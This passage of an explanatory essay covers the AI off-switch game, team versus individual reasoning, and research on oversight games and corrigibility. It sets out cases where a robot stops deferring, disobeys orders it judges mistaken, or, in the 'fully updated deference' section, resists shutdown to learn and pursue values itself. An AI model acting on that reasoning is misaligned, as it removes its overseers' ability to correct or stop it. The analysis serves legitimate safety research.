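This is almost exactly Hi-Lo. The reversed code is slightly worse because the human has to spend her own turn making the wrong thing, but a player who expects the other to use it does best to use it too. Choosing the best reply therefore doesn't rule out the reversed code, but a team reasoner picks the direct code because it belongs to the best plan. Neither the paper nor the thesis considers the reversed code in this example. In a different assistance game, Hadfield-Menell finds that communication can give the best possible learning, but that results can become arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes the human's actions differently from how she encodes them.

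In the hotel case, Alice's refusal stops the booking, so Rob never has to interpret it. The simplest off-switch game therefore avoids the problem.

### Sharing a payoff without sharing a plan

A sceptic could say that the rules don't make Rob a member of a team. The designer gives Rob the same payoffs as Alice, and Rob maximizes them like any other individual. If so, calling Rob a team member only means that Rob is an individual who wants what is good for Alice.

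Bacharach called players like this benefactors, people who adopt the group's payoff as their own but still reason individually. Gold reports Bacharach's proof that the best team plan is always an equilibrium for benefactors, but that they can have other equilibria too. In a common-payoff game, if either player could improve on the best plan by changing alone, it would not be the best plan. But a worse plan can also be one that neither player can improve alone, such as low for both in Hi-Lo or the reversed code for office supplies.

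The philosopher Raimo Tuomela, partly in work with Raul Hakli and Kaarlo Miller, similarly distinguishes pursuing a group's goal as a private individual (the "I-mode") from pursuing it as a member of the group (the "we-mode"). On the individual reading, Rob acts in the I-mode even though everything it does is for Alice's benefit.

More generosity would not turn one mode into the other. Gold and Colman consider players who each put a weight λ on their own payoff and 1 − λ on the other player's:

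λx + (1 − λ)y

In Hi-Lo the two players' payoffs, x and y, are always equal, so their weighted average is the same whatever the weight λ. The players therefore face the same two equilibria whether they are completely selfish or completely selfless. The same is true of Rob and Alice because they already share every payoff, so the only thing left to change is whether the agent is each individual or the team.

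Some changes of payoffs can, however, lead an individual reasoner to choose high in Hi-Lo. Suppose each player values an action by the best outcome it makes possible, whatever the other player actually does. High is then always worth 2 and low is always worth 1, so an individual reasoner chooses high. Players can also put weight γ on the actual payoff and weight δ on the best possible one. If both players choose low, each gets γ + δ, and a player who switches to high alone gets 2δ. Both choosing low therefore stops being an equilibrium when δ is greater than γ.

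The same method works for Rob. Deferring makes 18 possible, booking at once 10, and switching off 0. A robot that had these payoffs and gave no weight to the actual result would defer through individual reasoning alone. More generally, whenever the team includes every player and has a single best plan, payoffs of this kind lead individuals to do what team reasoners would do.

So we cannot tell team reasoning from every kind of individual reasoning by watching what the players do. But under these payoffs, Rob gets 18 if it asks and Alice refuses, and 0 if it switches itself off, although the booking does not go ahead in either case and the result for Alice is the same. Rob's payoff therefore differs from Alice's, so the game is no longer an assistance game. Someone also has to evaluate the joint plans before setting these payoffs, which is the main part of what a team reasoner does.

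Gold and Sugden accept that the same behaviour can come from either kind of reasoning. In their view, an intention is collective because of the reasoning that produced it. They illustrate this with two people who want the same resource. If they share it, each gets 2. If one demands it all and the other backs down, the one who demands gets 3 and the other gets 0. If they fight, each gets −5. Suppose that by custom the first always demands and the second always backs down. Each is making a best reply to the other, but we wouldn't say they are acting together.

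By this test, whether Rob and Alice form a team in the hotel case depends on how they arrived at the equilibrium. The sceptic is right that the payoffs do not make Rob a team member, but they do not make it a solitary maximizer either. The designer has to add a method of reasoning, because the payoffs do not include one.

### A goal that belongs to one member

Rob and Alice also differ from most teams in that their shared goal depends entirely on what Alice wants. Rob has no preferences about hotels, and if Alice changed her mind, the team's goal would change too, so it may seem odd to call this a joint enterprise.

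According to Gold, a team needs some objective, but the general idea of team reasoning places no constraints on what that objective is. It could therefore be one member's own goal. When two strangers push a car together, one of Gold and Sugden's examples of a short-lived group, the car may well belong to only one of them.

Whether a team devoted to Alice's interests raises a difficulty depends on whose version of the theory we use. It raises none on Bacharach's account. He expected a team's goal to respect its members' interests, but he treated this as a guess about human psychology. He allowed that a group's objective might make some members worse off, and he thought group identification could explain why people sacrifice their lives for nationalist movements.

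Sugden sets a stricter condition. He regards team reasoning as cooperation for mutual advantage, so it should leave every member better off by that member's own standards. In his later work, he compares the team's outcome with what each player could guarantee without relying on the other. Rob can guarantee an expected payoff of 10 by booking at once. Alice cannot guarantee more than 0, because Rob might switch itself off. The joint plan gives each of them 18, so it meets this condition.

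But it passes only because the model gives Rob a payoff equal to Alice's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that a robot that learns its owner wants coffee in the morning should want her to have coffee, not want any for itself. If "advantage" means a higher payoff, Rob gains from the plan as much as Alice does, but if it means that Rob's own life goes better, the model gives us no reason to say that Rob gains anything. Sugden's version of the theory therefore fits the robot case only formally, whereas Bacharach's fits it without that qualification.

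### A human who does not see a teammate

Alice might regard Rob as an appliance. If so, she doesn't think of the two of them as a single agent, and premise 2 of the argument is false.

Bacharach's conditions give mixed predictions about her. She and Rob have identical payoffs, so neither could profit by double-crossing the other. They also have an equilibrium worth 10 when 18 is available, which is the kind of situation he expected to bring the "us" frame to mind. But she and Rob have no common social group and may never meet face to face. The students who chose high in Hi-Lo don't show whether she would adopt the frame, since they were not deciding whether to treat a machine as a partner. Even among people, the frame is far from universal. Gold and Sugden report that when strangers play the Prisoner's Dilemma once for money, typically 40 to 50 per cent cooperate. Bacharach explained the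 split by supposing that only some players see the game as a problem for "us".

In the hotel case, Alice would play her part in the plan for purely private reasons, so her attitude makes no difference to what she does. Rob can count on her without assuming she feels any loyalty to the pair.

The explanation of why Rob defers depends on whether Alice identifies with the team. Bacharach described a restricted form of team reasoning for groups in which some people are known not to identify. Those who do identify take everyone else's behaviour as given and choose the best joint plan for themselves to follow. If Alice does not identify, Rob is a team of one, and its best plan is its best reply to what Alice will do. Rob still defers, but the team reading is now the same as the individual reading. On Sugden's account, Rob would have no assurance that Alice was reasoning as a team member, so it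 would not reason as one either.

A designer who wants the team reading to be true of Rob and Alice therefore has to think about Alice as well as Rob. In the office-supplies game, the designer could avoid this by writing a manual. If the human read there that the robot takes two staples to mean "make staples", she could choose her demonstration as a best reply to that rule, and neither she nor the robot would need to reason as a team.

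## Whether the two readings recommend different actions

So far, Rob has deferred under both readings. They could recommend different actions only if Rob cannot predict Alice's choice just by assuming that she acts in her own interest.

### Agreement in the basic game

The best joint plan in a common-payoff game is always a Nash equilibrium, so a robot that does its part in the plan is also making its best reply to a human who does hers. The two readings can recommend different actions only if best replies could also lead the pair to a worse equilibrium.

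The hotel game does have worse equilibria, and in all of them Rob books at once. Alice's policy in these equilibria can be anything that makes asking worth 10 or less, such as refusing everything or approving everything. If Rob defers, her best reply is to approve only the bookings she wants. Booking at once is worth 10 more than switching off, so Rob never switches itself off in equilibrium, and every equilibrium is worth either 18 or 10.

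Alice would have no reason to follow any of these policies if Rob did ask, so an individual reasoner that expects her to be rational can rule them all out by working backwards from her decision.

Suppose Rob trusts Alice less and thinks she may refuse everything because she dislikes requests from software. If p is the probability that she chooses sensibly, asking is worth 18p, which is more than the 10 from booking when p is above 5/9. A team reasoner that could not count on Alice would make the same calculation, because booking is worth 10 whatever she does.

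### A human who wants the opposite

In the model by Wängberg and colleagues, Alice always pursues her goal perfectly, but the goal may be the opposite of what is good for her, in which case she is "anti-rational". The value of the action is drawn at random first, then whether Alice is rational or anti-rational, and Rob sees neither result.

The action can be good or bad, and Alice can be rational or anti-rational, which gives four possible games. If she is rational, she and Rob want the same outcome. If she is anti-rational, the game is zero-sum, and in equilibrium Rob never defers. It books the good rooms, since she would refuse them, and switches itself off rather than propose bad ones that she would approve.

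Rob does not know which game it is in, so it averages over all four. Let g be the probability that the action is good, G its average value if it is good, and L its average value (a negative number) if it is bad. Let r⁺ and r⁻ be the probabilities that Alice is rational in the two cases. Deferring is then worth

g · r⁺ · G + (1 − g) · (1 − r⁻) · L

(The theorem as printed has r⁻ where it should have 1 − r⁻, but the proof has the right term.) Rob needs only these five numbers to use the formula, not its full prior. In the hotel case, g is 0.6, G is 30 and L is −20. If Alice has the same probability r of being rational about good and bad rooms, deferring is worth 26r − 8, and Rob should defer when r is above 9/13, or about 69%.

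Team reasoning would not change this answer. An anti-rational Alice shares no goal with Rob, so they cannot form a team, and Rob has to take her behaviour as given. Rob then arrives at the same average and the same threshold as it would by individual calculation.

### Deciding whether to watch

The two readings do recommend different actions if Alice has to commit before she hears from Rob. The following example does not come from the literature.

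Alice decides in the morning whether to watch her phone, before she knows which hotel Rob will find or whether Rob will ask her about it. Watching the phone lowers her payoff by 2 because she loses concentration. If Rob asks while she is watching, she approves or refuses as before. If Rob asks while she is ignoring the phone, it waits an hour and then books anyway, and the delay lowers the payoff by 1.

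| | Alice watches | Alice ignores her phone |
|---|---|---|
| Rob waits | 16 | 9 |
| Rob acts | 8 | 10 |

It is an equilibrium for Rob to wait and Alice to watch her phone, and also for Rob to book without asking and Alice to ignore her phone. The second is worse, but working backwards no longer rules it out, because neither player in it plans to do anything foolish. Alice is right to ignore her phone if Rob is going to book without asking, and Rob is right not to waste an hour waiting if she is going to ignore it.

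If Rob is a best replier, he has to estimate the probability p that Alice is watching. Waiting is worth 16p + 9(1 − p) and acting is worth 8p + 10(1 − p), so he waits if p is above 1/9. Alice watches if she thinks the probability that Rob will wait is above 2/9. Each needs a belief about the other, and the rules of the game don't determine what it should be. This is a milder form of the problem in the Hi-Lo game. If Rob is a team reasoner, he compares the payoffs in the four cells, sees that 16 is the highest, and waits.

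The condition is mild because p only has to be above 1/9 for Rob to wait. If Rob had no idea what Alice would do and gave each possibility an even chance, it would wait. It would act only if it was fairly sure that she was not watching, perhaps because she had ignored it for the past month. But if an unanswered proposal lapses, waiting for an inattentive Alice is worth 0 instead of 9. Rob then waits only if p is above 5/9, so at even odds it books without asking, while a team reasoner still waits.

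An individualist could answer that players can use risk dominance, as well as best replies, to choose an action. This test, proposed by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, multiplies what each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium, and favours the equilibrium with the larger product. Gold and Colman discuss a Stag Hunt game in which the test picks the worse equilibrium. Two hunters get 9 each if they both cooperate and 7 each if neither does, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and the other hunter gets 8. The products are 1 for cooperating and 49 for not cooperating.

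In the watching game, the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is 56 for waiting and watching and 2 for acting and ignoring, so risk dominance agrees with team reasoning. It always will in a two-by-two game with common payoffs, because a lone deviation from either equilibrium leads to one of the same two cells, and the loss is larger when starting from the better equilibrium. But risk dominance is a principle added to best-reply reasoning, and it won't make Rob wait if Rob has good evidence that Alice is ignoring her phone.

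### When a team reasoner defers less

Team reasoning doesn't always favour deference. Suppose Alice's watching lowers the payoff by 8.5 instead of 2, and the delay again lowers it by 1. The payoff is now 9.5 if the robot waits and Alice watches, and still 10 if the robot acts and Alice ignores it. Both are still equilibria. A best replier that expects Alice to watch will wait, because the 8.5 is lost either way and acting would yield only 1.5. A team reasoner acts, because the best plan for the two of them is for the robot to act and Alice to ignore it.

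Something similar happens at the original cost of 2 if Rob is unsure whether Alice reasons as a team member. According to Gold and Colman, Bacharach's team reasoner then maximizes the team's expected payoff, where ω is the probability that Alice reasons as a team member. Suppose she ignores her phone out of habit when she doesn't. The plan in which Rob waits and a team-minded Alice watches is then worth 16ω + 9(1 − ω). The plan in which Rob acts and Alice doesn't watch is worth 10, so Rob should wait if ω is above 1/7.

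A best replier with the same beliefs about Alice waits if the probability is above 1/9. At a probability of 1/8, it therefore waits, while the team reasoner books without asking. The best replier assumes Alice may watch whatever it does, whereas the team reasoner counts the 2 she would save under a plan in which she doesn't watch.

Sugden's version gives less guidance here. In it, Rob reasons as a team member only if he is assured that Alice will too. Gold and Colman report that in Sugden's later work, even a convention that is not the best available can count as a solution if it gives everyone more than they could guarantee alone. Neither Rob nor Alice can guarantee 10 alone, so a settled habit of acting and ignoring would qualify as team play, even though Rob would never ask.

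### The cost of asking

In the watching example, unlike the basic game, oversight reduces the payoff and Alice commits herself before she hears from Rob. The reduced payoff alone does not make the two readings recommend different actions.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study a penalty on communication without the early commitment. In their game, the human first sends the robot some examples of her preferences, such as which of two risotto recipes she likes better. The robot estimates her utility function from these and then acts, does nothing or defers. Deferring requires one more message. If messages carry any penalty, a robot with no uncertainty about her preferences never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. They conclude that a human who values her off switch should not penalize the robot for communicating with her.

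In the hotel case, if asking a question lowers the payoff by k, the value of deferring falls to 18 − k, so Rob asks as long as k is below 8. If Rob is already 90% sure that Alice would like the room, it won't ask if k is above 0.5. But the best joint plan changes at the same points, so the two readings still agree.

The early commitment makes the difference, and a message could remove that difference. Alice wants Rob to wait only if she is going to watch, so she has no reason to say "I'll be watching" unless she means it. Aumann argued that players in the Stag Hunt learn nothing from each other's promises, because each wants the other to cooperate whatever he means to do himself. Gold and Colman accept this argument, but it doesn't apply to Rob and Alice. A phone that buzzed whenever Rob had a question would work even better than a message, since Alice could then decide after hearing from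 Rob, and working backwards would again be enough.

Some settings don't allow this. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), Overman and Bayati have the AI choose whether to act or ask at the same moment as the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. They do this because people cannot monitor every decision as it happens. The human can change what the AI does only if it asks and she oversees. In the shared-payoff version, both players lose a large amount for an unsafe action and small amounts for asking and for overseeing.

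Overman and Bayati prove that the safe joint policy with the lowest oversight cost is an equilibrium, provided each player considers only alternatives that are also safe. This leaves room for an unsafe equilibrium elsewhere. If the AI always acts, overseeing it costs something and prevents nothing. If the human always trusts it, asking is equally useless. However large the penalty for an accident, neither player can avoid it alone. (This follows from their payoffs, although they do not discuss it.)

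Another of their theorems is that if the AI gains by switching from asking to acting, the switch cannot make the human worse off. This also holds in the watching game, where Rob's switch from waiting to acting while Alice is ignoring her phone raises both payoffs from 9 to 10. But the switch also takes them to the equilibrium whose payoff is 6 below that of the best one.

In a simulation, Overman and Bayati's two players avoided this trap without any team reasoning. The AI's usual route across a grid passed through lava in three places, and the human could only replace a dangerous step with a random safe one. The penalty was 50 for an accident and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The players learned separately, by trial and error, and both began by intervening about half the time. Accidents fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds, and the players ended up intervening 28.2% of the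 time.

It probably helped that the players started with a chance of oversight near 1 in 2. With these penalties, asking at a single dangerous step is the better choice whenever that chance is above 1 in 500. If the human had almost never checked, the AI might have learned not to ask. Overman and Bayati also trained a pair of language models on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, but a model also played the human there, and they leave tests with real overseers to later work.

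### A question as a warning

The published case closest to a conflict between the readings is in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), which builds on the off-switch game. In this case, a warehouse robot's sensors show that a shelf is about to give way. Pulling an item from it at high speed would be worth −840 to the operator, while the same move on a sound shelf would be worth 430. The operator cannot see the fault and puts its probability at 30%, so she values the move at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

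An operator who attaches no meaning to the robot's question will let the robot proceed. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf comes down. Tong compares this with the team optimum, in which the robot asks only about faulty shelves and the operator takes the question as a warning. The robot thinks there is an even chance that she has the preferences described, so asking about a faulty shelf saves 420 on average, or 320 after subtracting the 100 for asking. Since 30% of shelves are faulty, the team plan gains 0.3 × 320 = 96 on average over never asking.

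The operator in this comparison is not a very good individual reasoner, which weakens the apparent win for the team reading. If she knew that the robot asked only about faulty shelves, stopping it would be her own best reply. Both patterns are equilibria, as in the watching game, but the pair lacks a reason to expect the better one. Tong calls the gap the price of communication that is not credible.

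Repeating the game can make the two readings recommend the same action. In Tong's multi-round version, the operator may learn from past outcomes that the robot's proposals are dangerous. The robot can also accept a lower payoff in one round by asking the operator when she will not intervene, so that she oversees it in the next. A robot calculating individually has reason enough to do this if it cares about later rounds.

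### Ten bookings in a row

Repetition can also give Rob a reason to avoid the off switch. Suppose Rob has ten hotels to book one after another, each with a value drawn from the original range of −40 to 60, and a single refusal switches Rob off for good.

If Alice judges each booking on its own merits, asking every time is worth only about 45, because Rob can expect to be switched off after two or three proposals, while never asking is worth 100. Rob's best response to Alice's approach is to book the first eight hotels without asking and ask about the last two, which is worth about 109.

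A team reasoner would plan Alice's part as well as Rob's. In the best plan, which yields about 111, she accepts a bad booking if Rob's future help is worth more to her than the booking's harm. Rob can then ask every time without losing anything. For the first seven hotels, Alice says yes to everything, even a stay worth −40, because losing Rob would be worse. Rob formally defers to her throughout, but she would use her veto only in the last three bookings. An individual reasoner that expected Alice to think ahead like this would also ask.

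Changing the rules has a far larger effect than changing how Rob reasons. If Alice can turn down one booking without switching Rob off, asking every time is worth 180 and is the recommended action under both readings.

### Several robots and one human

The individual reading has a different problem when several robots answer to the same human. Agrawal and colleagues give each robot the usual three moves and have all the robots choose at once. The human knows the true payoffs but sometimes makes mistakes. Everyone receives the same payoff, but the robots can disagree beforehand about what it is likely to be.

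A robot is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the other robots had switched themselves off. A group is corrigible if all robots waiting is an equilibrium and, in every equilibrium where no robot randomizes, waiting is at least as good for each robot as acting or switching off.

Individual corrigibility is enough for the group if payoffs are additive, meaning that two actions together are worth the sum of their separate values. Whatever the second robot does then adds the same amount to each of the first robot's options, so it doesn't affect which option is best. If both wait, the human's choice among the four possible combinations splits into one decision for each action. Each robot therefore faces the problem it would face alone, and the result holds for any number of robots and any beliefs.

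A small departure from additivity can lead a robot to act when it would have waited alone. In one example, a robot values its action at 0.4 on average and waits unless that value exceeds 0.5. If the two robots get a bonus of 0.15 for acting together, the value rises to 0.55 when the other robot acts, so the first will act too.

In Agrawal and colleagues' main example, a firm has two advertising campaigns, each run by a robot under the same manager. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each robot expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. Each cell below lists the value the first robot expects, then the value the second expects.

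| | Second acts | Second waits | Second switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each robot would wait if the other were off, since it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. With both on, the only equilibrium without randomizing has both launch without asking. A robot that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the robot expects to do harm, and launching prevents this. Each robot would rather both wait than both launch. But if both are waiting, the first robot can gain 0.02 by launching, and the second then does better to launch too.

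Whether team reasoning among the robots would help depends on why they fail to wait. It would help in an example from an earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues, in which two nations' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. If both wait for their governments, each gets 6, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. The game has two equilibria, one where both systems wait and one where both act. A system that chooses its best reply waits only if it thinks the chance that the other will wait is above 1/3. Team reasoners would both wait, although rival nations may struggle to give each other the assurance that Sugden's theory requires.

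The advertising robots have a harder problem because they disagree about which plan is best. The first robot's favourite, at 0.49, is to wait while the second switches off, and the second robot's favourite is the reverse. If each did its part in its own favourite plan, both would wait, but only by luck, since each would be wrong about what the other would do. Before they can reason as a team, they have to agree on whose beliefs determine the plan.

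Suppose they settle it by treating each robot's beliefs as equally likely to be right. The value of each cell is then the average of its two numbers. This average is 0.395 if both robots wait, which is the highest in the table, and 0 if both launch. Waiting is also each robot's best move whatever the other does. If the second robot launches, for example, the first gets 0.105 by waiting and 0 by launching or switching off. Once the robots have pooled their beliefs this way, they no longer need team reasoning to make them wait.

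## When the human makes mistakes

Rob never loses by asking Alice, provided she always chooses what is best for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this assumption untenable in many situations. In their example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. Offering the child a prominent off switch would be reckless. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to school, and if something were wrong with its driving, a toddler would struggle to see what, let alone respond appropriately.

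In this example R has little left to learn, and H is a poor judge. The paper's second theorem shows how these two factors together determine whether R should defer.

### A human who errs when little is at stake

The theorem's main application is to a noisily rational human, who makes mistakes at random but makes fewer of them when more is at stake. She lets the action proceed with probability

π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U_a/β))

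The parameter β measures how error-prone the human is, in the same units as U_a. When β is close to 0 she is almost perfectly rational, and when it is very large she chooses almost at random. If an action is worth β to her, she wrongly vetoes it 27% of the time. The error rate falls to about 5% at a value of 3β and below 1% at 5β. She wrongly approves equally harmful actions at the same rates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that this is a very simple kind of error and that real human decisions are much harder to model.

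### Theorem 2, term by term

Suppose R's prior for U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Theorem 2 then gives the incentive to defer as

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U_a)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

The second term is a loss. C is the event that H corrects R, overriding what R would have done without her. A correction is a veto if μ is positive, because R would have acted, and an approval if μ is negative, because R would have switched itself off. |μ| · Pr(C) is what R would expect to lose if these corrections were unrelated to U_a. For example, if an action were worth 4 on average and lightning stopped it a quarter of the time, the expected loss would be 1.

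The first term is the gain that has to outweigh this loss. π′ is the slope of H's approval curve, or how much more likely she is to approve a slightly better action. E[π′] is the average slope under R's prior, and the paper describes it as a loose measure of her rationality. The theorem multiplies it by σ² because a link between her approval and the action's value is more useful when that value could vary widely. For a normal prior, this product equals the covariance between approval and value from the earlier analysis of random approval. If the average slope is zero or negative, R cannot gain by deferring.

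For a noisily rational human, the average slope is

E[π′] = E[π · (1 − π)] / β

A large β lowers it because her answers depend less on U_a. The numerator is largest when R cannot tell whether she will approve, and close to 0 when her answer is predictable. A human who vetoes nearly everything therefore gives R little reason to ask, even if her few approvals are sound. (The proof as printed interchanges the cases of positive and negative μ, but the theorem is correct.)

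### A threshold for deference

Using Theorem 2 still requires averaging over the whole prior. In 2026, Agrawal and colleagues proved that there is a much simpler test for a noisily rational human. Deferring is at least as good as R's other two moves exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

Their proof works by shifting the bell curve. When μ is positive, it goes like this:

1. R's best alternative is to act, so Δ is the average of −U_a · (1 − π(U_a)).
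2. The veto probability 1 − π(U_a) equals e^(−U_a/2β) divided by e^(U_a/2β) + e^(−U_a/2β). The denominator is the same for U_a and −U_a.
3. Multiplying a normal curve by e^(−U_a/2β) gives another normal curve, apart from a positive constant. It has the same width, but its mean is μ − σ²/2β.
4. Under this shifted curve, R has to average U_a divided by the symmetric denominator. If the new mean is 0, the positive and negative values cancel and Δ is 0. If it is above 0, the positive values win and Δ is negative, because of the minus sign in the first step. If it is below 0, Δ is positive.

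When μ is negative, the result follows from the symmetry that Agrawal and colleagues proved for all priors.

If R expects an action to be worth 4 and the human has β = 2, the threshold is σ²/4, so acting and deferring are equally good for R when σ = 4. The table gives both terms of Theorem 2 for σ = 3, 4 and 5.

| σ | Gain, σ² · E[π′] | Loss, \|μ\| · Pr(C) | Δ | R's best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
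| 3 | 0.53 | 0.76 | −0.23 | Act |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | Act or defer |
| 5 | 1.31 | 1.02 | 0.29 | Defer |

R assigns the action a 9% chance of being harmful at σ = 3 and a 21% chance at σ = 5. The human is equally error-prone in all three rows. She corrects R more often in the last row, but more of her corrections stop a harmful action.

The same test shows how error-prone a human can be before R stops asking her. With μ = 4 and σ = 5, R defers to anyone whose β is at most 3.125. In the car example, σ is small and the toddler's β is large, so the condition fails and R doesn't defer. If μ is 0, the condition holds for every β, because R is indifferent between acting and switching itself off, and any link between the human's answers and U_a gives it a reason to ask her.

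### How learning ends deference

Learning can also make R stop deferring, even when the human is no less reliable than before. Suppose R begins with μ = 4 and σ = 5, so it would defer to a human with β = 2. Before choosing, it receives evidence about her preferences that is as precise as its prior and leaves the mean at 4. Its standard deviation falls to about 3.5, below the break-even value of 4, so R now acts without asking.

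Unless μ is 0, R stops deferring to any error-prone human once it is certain enough, which happens when σ falls below the square root of 2β|μ|. R defers for longer if the human is more careful. If her β were 0.1 instead of 2, R would defer until σ fell to about 0.9. If she is perfectly rational, learning never makes deference a bad choice, because Δ falls towards 0 but never below it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, defends a more general objection known as the problem of fully updated deference. The article on *updated deference* describes an AI that considers three utility functions possible and believes that humans know which is right. The AI has begun to optimize the first when its programmers approach the shutdown button, so it concludes that the first is wrong. It could then guess between the other two, pursue a mixture of them, or let the programmers switch it off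 and pursue their own goals.

At this point the AI seems to have good reason to accept shutdown. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, gives a simple version of the calculation. If two equally likely functions remain and no action does well on both, a guess or an even mixture achieves on average half of what is possible. The AI therefore prefers shutdown if the humans would achieve more than half without it. If many functions remain, the humans would need to achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

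But the AI can also refuse to be switched off, watch the humans until it knows which function is right, and then optimize that function itself. If it is better at optimizing it than the humans are, it expects a better outcome from doing this than from shutdown. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

If a designer tried to prevent this by making the AI believe that it can't learn the right function by watching people, the AI would not accept shutdown. It accepts shutdown only if it believes that what people do is closely related to the right function, and in that case it can learn from what they do. If no observation could reduce its uncertainty, the AI would eventually optimize the average of the remaining functions, just as Rob treats an uncertain hotel as worth 10 when he has nobody to ask.

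This argument holds even if the humans never press the wrong button, as long as the AI can eventually do more with their knowledge than they can. The original game leaves this option out because R can get further information only from H's answer.

Russell replied to the objection in the same post that "do nothing, keep observing" is itself an action that R could propose to H. By Theorem 1, R should ask her about any action unless it is certain of her answer. He also said that an AI with a broad prior would act cautiously and ask permission while it could still learn more. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which may be long before it is certain. He added that the AI can foresee that moment and will protect itself in advance.

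Russell's first reply works only if H never errs. If she is noisily rational, the threshold applies to "keep observing" as to any other action, so a robot confident enough in the value of observing will do it without permission. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the two men really disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct.

Another possible remedy is to keep σ high by making R less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulation where R got a noisy observation of a customer's preferences. When R treated the observation as noisier than it was, R had more incentive to defer but produced less value for the customer. Value was highest when R's uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from excess uncertainty grew with the number of actions R could choose from.

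### A robot that receives orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which shares three authors with the original paper, models a robot that receives many orders from the same human. In each round, H orders R to take an action, and R decides whether to take it. Both want the same outcome, but only H knows her preferences. R learns about them from her orders, which may be mistaken.

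The paper measures two things in each round:

- **Obedience** is the probability that R follows H's order.
- **Autonomy advantage** is the extra reward that R expects from its own choice compared with following the order.

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of 0 because it does exactly what H orders. R can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

The best possible robot uses all the orders it has received to work out the average of H's likely preferences, then chooses the action that scores highest on that average. It can always obey, so its advantage is never negative. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot obeys every order if and only if H is rational.

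In the first half of the proof, H never errs, so R can rule out any preferences under which one of her orders would have been a mistake. Her latest order is best under all the preferences that remain, so it is also best on average. In the second half, H sometimes errs. If R's prior allows for H's true preferences, its estimate eventually settles on them. R can then recognize her mistakes and would do better to correct them than to obey.

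In their simulation, R chose among ten actions in each round, and the value of each action depended on ten features. H was noisily rational, with β = 2. R estimated her preferences by maximum likelihood, which picks the preferences that make her past orders most probable and ignores any prior. This takes less computation than the best possible method. As R learned, its autonomy advantage rose to the maximum and its obedience fell, until it followed H only when her order was the best available. When H was more error-prone, R's eventual advantage was larger but took longer to reach, because her orders were poorer evidence of her preferences.

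By the end of this simulation, R obeys H whenever she is right and disobeys only her mistaken orders, so it is not pursuing goals of its own when it disobeys. This depends on R having an accurate model of what H might care about. If the model is missing features that matter to her, R can do worse than a robot that always obeys.

The robot in the simulation also starts out unusually obedient. Milli and colleagues prove that it follows a noisily rational human's first order if any robot that acts on an estimate of her preferences would. The best possible robot may reject even a first order that would be right under some preferences, because its prior makes those preferences unlikely. It is also more sensitive to a wrong estimate of β. With a wrong β, the maximum-likelihood robot misjudges the strength of all her preferences by the same factor, so it still chooses the same action.

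### A misleading answer about the hotel

In Neth's version of the problem, Alice's answer is the reverse of what she wants with a small probability ε, no matter how much is at stake. Neth suggests that Rob may mishear her over a noisy channel, or that she may lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or mislead Rob for strategic reasons. Rob again has the confident prior from −10 to 90, under which it is 90% sure that she would like the hotel.

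If Alice wants the room, it is worth 45 on average, and if she doesn't, it is worth −5. Deferring is therefore worth

0.9 · (1 − ε) · 45 + 0.1 · ε · (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking without asking is worth 40. Rob should therefore stop asking when ε is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2%.

The threshold is low because Rob gains little by asking. Perfect answers would improve the result by only 0.5, while each mistaken refusal loses a booking worth 45 on average. With the earlier prior, from −40 to 60, Rob would keep asking as long as Alice's error rate stayed below almost 31%. With a prior from −1 to 99, it would stop asking if she erred more than about once in 10,000 answers. Neth makes the general point that, for any error rate above zero, Rob will book without asking if its prior favors booking strongly enough.

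Which answers Alice gets wrong matters a great deal. Suppose she is noisily rational instead, so that most of her mistakes concern rooms she hardly cares about. With the prior from −10 to 90, Rob would keep asking until β reached about 6.6, when nearly 8% of her answers would be wrong. This comparison uses Neth's prior but is not in the paper. Misheard answers could affect any booking, important or not, and are closer to Neth's model.

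A designer could try to solve the problem by making Rob ignore the possibility of misleading answers. Neth thinks this may not be feasible, depending on how the designer trains the system. It would also make the system worse at tasks that require a realistic view of people, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

### Why deferring is not the same as learning

Rob meets all the conditions of I. J. Good's theorem in this example, so it should never turn down free information. Yet at an error rate of 2%, it does better by booking than by deferring. Neth resolves this apparent contradiction by pointing out that deferring gives Rob information but also takes away its choice, because Rob cannot hear a refusal and then book anyway.

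If Alice errs 2% of the time, deferring is worth 40.5 − 0.82 = 39.68. If Rob could instead hear her answer and then decide for itself, it would book after an approval. It would also book after a refusal, because there would still be about a 16% chance that Alice wants the room, and booking would be worth 2.8 on average. Since Rob would book whatever Alice said, listening is worth 40, the same as booking without asking.

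Below the 1.2% threshold, Rob would follow Alice's answer even if it were free not to, so giving up the choice makes no difference. Above it, Rob would book even if she refused, so giving up the choice lowers the expected payoff.

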